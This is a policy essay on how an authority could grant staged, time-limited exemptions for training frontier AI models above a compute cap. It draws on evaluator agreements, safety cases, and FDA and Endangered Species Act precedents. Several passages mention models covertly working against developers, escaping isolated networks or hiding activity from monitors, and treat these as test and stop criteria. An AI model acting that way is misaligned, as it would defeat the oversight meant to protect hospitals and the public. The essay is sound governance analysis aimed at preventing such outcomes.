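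OpenAI's program is much narrower than Altman's promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR had proposed a broad survey that included internal incidents, but it will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

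Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can limit an investigation it permits. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers. The team can see training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the company may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavorable.

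Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for such work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

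One part of the agreement would work well in a law. Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is much more informative to readers than ordinary silence.

These evaluators study alignment and safeguards, and the companies have a large say in what they ask, so none of them would tell an authority whether the hospital-software run is necessary. An authority deciding on an exemption would need the right to send in its own people to ask its own questions, including which smaller models the developer tried and how long it worked on them.

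### What a safety case contains and who can challenge it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. The developer has to connect each result to a claim, so that a critic can see which claims would fail if the result were wrong.

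For the hospital-software model, the main claim might be that it will do no serious harm while 20 vetted engineers use it on an isolated network. That depends on smaller claims, such as that nobody can steal the weights, the model can't leave the network, and the engineers would notice and undo a bad repair. The evidence that the model can't leave the network might be the results of a month of attempts to break out. The developer should also list its assumptions (such as that no engineer is working for an attacker) and the discoveries that would make it withdraw the main claim.

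OpenAI now wants something like a safety case before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behavior. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

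*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI internally reviews the case for a training run. After the training team writes its case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

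The dissenting report is a particularly good idea because its author has seen the same evidence as the team. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. However, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run. An authority should receive the dissenting report and the team's answer along with the safety case, and let objectors on its own staff question the authors.

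The authority should also ask for the documents the company used to make its decision. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he worries that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. The developer would need a second argument, with the same structure, for the claim that no satisfactory alternative exists.

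### What rivals may tell each other

A developer that claims a rival is close behind, or that no rival has a suitable tool, needs information that only its rivals have. Competition law may stop them from sharing it. American and European law forbid agreements between companies that restrict competition, and courts may treat an exchange of launch dates or training plans as a sign of such an agreement. Two developers could say they were sharing information for safety while agreeing to release new models more slowly and keep prices up. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

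The risk depends on what the companies share. A warning about a new way for models to escape their test environment helps a rival avoid an accident and reveals little about strategy. But if a company shares its schedule of future training runs, a rival can work out when to slow down without falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set safety standards from early 2027, and they should keep launch plans out of its meetings unless the law clearly permits sharing them.

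An authority can avoid most of the difficulty by questioning each company separately. If the hospital-software developer claims that a foreign-owned rival will train a similar model within three months, the authority could ask the domestic companies what they know, check their answers against its own intelligence, and tell the applicant only whether it accepts the claim. Even a yes or no can reveal a secret when there are only two possible rivals, so the authority should sometimes keep that part of its reasons confidential. To assess alternatives, its own staff can run the competitor's small models on the test flaws, so neither company has to see the other's technology.

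The legislature can also grant an explicit exception from competition law for information that companies send to the authority. The exception should not cover private meetings between companies, because the authority can pass on whatever a rival needs to know.

### Evidence that only the restricted training can produce

Some evidence does not exist yet. Nobody can be certain that a model trained with 10^26 operations will find the critical flaws until somebody trains it, and the law forbids training it without that proof. A staged exemption avoids this problem by permitting a little of the restricted activity at a time. The developer must justify each stage with evidence from the previous one, and the run stays paused until the authority agrees.

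In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller runs produced more evidence about alignment and safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, the company keeps its training systems off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI judges these reviews itself, whereas under an exemption the authority would judge them.

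Suppose the competitor's group of small models misses 24 critical flaws in hospital software. The exemption might then look like this:

| Stage | What the developer may do | What it must show to continue | What would end the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cap | Train models of up to 10^25 operations | Larger models find more of the 24 flaws, and hired attackers fail to steal the weights | A model below the cap finds all 24, or size makes no difference |
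| First exempt stage | Train to 2 × 10^25 on computers with no internet connection | The model finds at least 6 flaws and cannot escape | It finds fewer than 6, or the isolation fails |
| Second exempt stage | Continue to 5 × 10^25 | It finds at least 14 and still cannot escape | It finds fewer than 14, or hides what it is doing from the monitors |
| Third exempt stage | Continue to 10^26 | It finds at least 22, and independent experts cannot use it to break out | It finds fewer than 22, or the experts break out |
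| Private use | Let 20 vetted engineers repair hospital software on an isolated network | The repairs work, and monitoring finds no serious misbehavior | A theft attempt succeeds, or repairs endanger patients |

Training can also end early if the model already finds 22 flaws at 5 × 10^25 operations, because the developer has then achieved its purpose with a smaller breach of the cap and no longer needs the last stage. Publishing the weights is not on the list and would require a new application.

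By approving a project in stages, an authority may be able to allow one it would otherwise have to refuse. Suppose the authority is certain that no alternative exists but only 90% sure that the project is safe. As before, an unsafe run does 20 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. Granting the whole run at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for refusing it.

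Suppose that an unsafe project does 1 unit of harm during the first exempt stage and the other 20 if it continues. If the tests at the first stop catch 80% of unsafe projects and never fail a safe one, a project that passes is about 98% likely to be safe, which is above the 95% that the authority needs. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1 for the first stage plus 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 for the unsafe projects that pass, or 0.5, which is better than either refusing or granting everything at once.

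If the tests caught only 30% of unsafe projects, a project that passed would be about 93% likely to be safe. That would still be too low for the authority to allow the next stage, so the first stage would have created a risk without any benefit. Before the authority allows any training above the cap, it should check that at least one possible test result would justify allowing more.

The developer will find each stop harder to accept than the last. At 2 × 10^25 operations it has used a fifth of the planned computing, and at 5 × 10^25 it has used half. By then it can complain that a refusal would waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials may be reluctant to enforce a condition they wrote before the money was spent. The authority should set the passing scores before the first stage and disregard money already spent.

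Developers usually give a model further training at the end to bring out its abilities, so a half-trained model may look weaker than it is. Each time training pauses for testing, engineers should finish a copy the way they plan to finish the final model and test that copy too. If the project ends early, the partly trained weights are still above the cap and a thief could use them, so the exemption should say from the start whether the developer must delete them or may keep them under guard.

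## Deadlines, emergencies and expiry of exemptions

Under a staged exemption, the developer stops at each test until the authority agrees to the next stage. The law therefore needs a rule for what happens if the authority doesn't answer. Suppose the hospital-software developer has to prove its case, but 90 days of silence count as approval. An authority that is still testing on day 90 would then have to stop the run, probably by proving to a court that the run is dangerous. If silence counts as refusal, the developer keeps the burden of proof and is also the one harmed by the delay.

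### When the authority runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty", and there might be no findings to publish.

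In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan accepts that there are good reasons not to let one government body censor releases, but suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would instead require a developer that disagrees with the government about whether a precaution is adequate to halt further development or deployment until they settle the dispute.

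A missed deadline forces a decision without the test results, so the law should set whichever default does less harm on average. Suppose the authority fails to finish testing 30 projects, of which 24 deserve an exemption and 6 are unsafe. As before, an unsafe run does 20 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. Approving all 30 would do 120 units of harm, and refusing all 30 would do 24. Approving by default would do less harm only if more than about 95% of the untested projects deserved an exemption. That may be true of university projects slightly above a cap, but probably not of the largest runs.

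Each default also gives somebody a reason to delay. If silence means approval, a developer gains by submitting thousands of pages that the authority can't read in time, and an official can grant a weak application without defending the decision by waiting for the deadline to pass. If silence means refusal, a timid official can avoid approving a strong application in the same way. The authority's time limit should therefore start only when the application is complete, and the authority should have to give written reasons for any extension. After one extension, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision, though not an approval.

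The default also affects whether applicants will agree to wait. Under the US Endangered Species Act, the government must review projects that could harm protected species before it permits them. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* reproduces a rule that the review of a private applicant's project may not last 150 days or more without the applicant's consent. An applicant that still needs permission has a reason to consent, but it would have little reason if silence meant approval.

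### Emergency use of medicines

In some emergencies, the ordinary rules are too slow even when the authority acts promptly. American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize unapproved drugs, tests and devices after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains that the threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease and that the product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks. The FDA must also conclude that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative and that the product "may be effective", which is a lower standard than for ordinary approval.

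*Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) likewise describes the emergency route as having a lower standard. The law requires less proof that a product works, but it still requires that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative. This is sensible because people can die while waiting for better evidence, but an approved product that is already available removes most of the reason for taking a risk. The FDA may treat an approved product as unavailable if supplies can't fully meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, some patients are allergic to it.

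The FDA can revoke an authorization when these conditions no longer hold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it allowed hospitals to use respirators that the federal workplace-safety institute had not approved. By mid-2021 the domestic supply of approved respirators had grown, and the FDA told hospitals to stop using the others, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA no longer authorizes non-NIOSH respirators, respirator decontamination* (2021). The FDA's *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of a Medical Device During COVID-19* (2021) describes a revocation based on new evidence about the product itself. Tests suggested that respirators might no longer fit or filter properly after a single cycle in a decontamination device.

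An AI law could copy this route for emergencies in which a suitable model already exists. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals through a flaw that no available tool can find. Training a new model would take months, but a developer may already have trained a suitable one under an exemption for another purpose. The authority could let hospital engineers use that model on early evidence that it helps, or let them start before applying for permission, as Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows police to do. The authority should not allow emergency publication of weights, because revoking the permission would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

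### Exemptions for national security

The Endangered Species Act has two routes to an exemption for a project that would jeopardize a species, both through a committee of senior officials nicknamed the "God Squad". One, under section 7(h), requires at least five members to find that there are no reasonable and prudent alternatives, and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of courses of action that would conserve the species. The applicant must also not have made irreversible commitments that rule out alternatives. A similar condition in an AI law would stop a developer from citing money already spent as a reason for an exemption.

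Under section 7(j), the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody obtained an exemption this way until 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his finding on 13 March, and the committee voted unanimously on 31 March to exempt oil and gas exploration, development and production in the Gulf of Mexico (Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026)). The ordinary procedure allows about 190 days from application to decision. The committee had previously granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992 (Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026)).

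Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt oil and gas production, which would disrupt military operations. E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption* quotes him saying the lawsuits were "beginning to chill oil and gas development". *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counters that the Endangered Species Act was not constraining production and that the government had denied no permits.

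According to the Congressional Research Service, the companies had also been following the alternatives and other protective measures that government biologists required. These included precautions against ships hitting Rice's whales, whose population a 2022 assessment estimated at 51. With those alternatives already in use, the committee could hardly have found under section 7(h) that no reasonable alternative existed. It concluded that the security finding made that test irrelevant, although the Congressional Research Service considers the statute unclear about which procedures still apply after such a finding.

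The courts have not yet decided whether national security required the exemption. In June, a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the risks to marine species because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). In November, a district court in Washington dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself, including a challenge to Hegseth's finding, because only appeals courts may hear them (RTTNews, *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026).

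Environmental groups had already withdrawn their petitions in the appeals courts, though they can still appeal the November rulings. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the remaining case, which oil and gas interests brought, is about whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, will hear it on 6 January 2027.

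A similar route in an AI law could replace the developer's proof of safety and necessity with one official's finding. Almost any frontier model could have a military use, and hospitals and power grids are critical infrastructure, so the hospital-software developer would have good reason to approach the Defense Department first. It could also claim that a foreign rival was close behind without giving the authority any evidence. The Gulf exemption covers leases issued through 2029, and activities under those leases may continue for decades. An AI exemption this broad could cover a developer's future models as well as the one officials considered.

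Security officials may still have secret intelligence that justifies acting quickly. The law on emergency medicines handles this better. In certain military emergencies, the Secretary of Defense must make the request, but the FDA must still find that no adequate alternative is available. An AI law could likewise let the Secretary establish that a project is urgent, while the authority's security-cleared staff decide whether it is safe and whether an alternative exists.

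An emergency exemption should also expire quickly. ARI proposes that emergency orders halting a model lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Emergency permission to use a restricted model could have the same limit.

### How quickly alternatives appear

A finding that no alternative exists can become outdated much faster for AI than for respirators or oil wells. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so hospitals could use one without waiting for its developer to offer a service.

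The lag between open models and the frontier depends on the task and how researchers measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average estimate, the average lag would be nearly eight months.

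For hospital software, coding ability is more relevant than a general score. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two recent open models could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the closed models behind Anthropic's rapid growth. The authority would still have to test such models on the critical flaws, because they may not match the closed models on every task.

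The best closed models are also improving quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The puzzles differ from hospital software, but an authority that had concluded in March that no model could solve them would have needed to test again within months.

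The authority can estimate how quickly its finding that no satisfactory alternative exists becomes outdated. Suppose that while none exists, there is a 5% chance each month that one will appear. An authority that starts 80% confident in its finding will be 0.8 × 0.95^*t* confident after *t* months if it learns nothing new. This falls below the 70% required in the earlier example after three months. If the authority starts at 95%, it takes six months. If training and testing take nine months, an initial confidence of 80% falls to about 50% before anyone uses the model. Before allowing private use, the authority should therefore reassess whether the model is still needed.

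An open model that finds the critical flaws would help attackers too, so the hospital-software developer has limited time to repair the software before attackers get a similar tool. If they are likely to get one in four months, an exemption that lets engineers work slowly for two years makes little sense.

### Terms for the hospital-software exemption

Permission to train should last for the planned nine months plus a short allowance for delays, subject to the tests at each stage. Permission for private use could then last six months and be renewable. An expiry date returns the burden of proof to the developer. If a competitor releases a tool and nobody can tell whether it is good enough, the exemption ends unless the developer can justify renewing it, whereas the authority would have to justify revoking a permanent exemption. Governments that wanted more methyl bromide similarly had to submit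 new nominations.

The developer should apply for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires and test the best tools then available. It should use newly discovered flaws in these tests, because engineers will have repaired the old ones and competitors may have trained their models on them. During the exemption, it should report every three months on the flaws it has found, the repairs hospitals have installed and any promising alternatives. It should report a theft attempt or an escape immediately.

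| Event | What happens | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| The authority misses the deadline for the first decision | The developer waits, and can go to court after one 30-day extension | The developer still has to justify the exemption |
| A competitor releases a promising tool during the term | Private use continues while the authority tests the tool | The authority must show that the tool is satisfactory before revoking the exemption |
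| A serious incident occurs | The authority suspends use immediately | The authority needs reasonable grounds to suspend, and the developer must show that it has fixed the problem before resuming |
| The six-month term ends | Use stops, unless the developer applied on time and the authority is late, in which case it may continue for up to 30 days | The developer must justify the exemption again |

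A model still exists after its exemption ends. American law requires the disposal of unapproved medical products after an emergency authorization ends, but patients who have started treatment may continue if their doctor considers it necessary. Hospital engineers could similarly keep using the model for 30 days to finish repairs in progress, unless the authority ended the exemption because the model was dangerous. Ending the exemption would not undo its benefits, because hospitals would keep the repairs.

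After that, the developer should normally delete the weights. Keeping a sealed copy would avoid another training run if the model were needed again, but somebody might steal the copy. If there is a 1% chance of theft each year and a theft would do 60 units of harm, the expected harm from storage is 0.6 units a year. If having the model ready in an emergency would prevent 3 units of harm, storage is worthwhile only if the chance of such an emergency is more than 20% a year.

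Deletion has to include backups and partly trained versions. Nobody can prove afterwards that no copy remains, so the developer should log every copy from the beginning and delete them all in front of an inspector. The exemption should also forbid the developer from training a successor on the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, a successor below the cap might retain much of the dangerous ability after the original is deleted.

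### The cost of short terms

Short exemption terms make it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose a training run costs $300 million and earns $100 million in each six-month term. If the developer has an 80% chance of each renewal, it can expect five terms and $500 million in revenue. With a 50% chance, it can expect only two terms and $200 million, so it would not start the run.

Short exemption terms may rightly discourage a project if the authority is likely to refuse renewal because alternatives will soon exist, since the model's extra benefits will then be short-lived too. But if refusals depend on unreliable tests or a change of officials, short terms will discourage projects that would have remained useful. The authority should therefore set the tests and passing scores for renewal when it first grants the exemption.

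Frequent reviews cost money as well. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *T* the length of a term in months, *r* the monthly chance that an alternative appears, and *h* the monthly harm from using a model that is no longer needed, mostly through the continuing risk of theft. Reviews cost *c*/*T* a month. If the authority notices an alternative only at the next review, unnecessary use lasts about half a term on average, which adds a cost of about *rhT*/2 a month. The total is lowest when

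*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

Suppose a review costs $1 million, the chance that a new alternative appears is 5% a month, and unnecessary use does $1 million of harm a month. The best term for an exemption is then about six months. If the harm is $10 million a month, the best term is two months. The formula is only a rough guide, since the authority may learn of an alternative before the next review. By the same formula, cheaper reviews, such as standard tests shared by all applicants, justify shorter terms.
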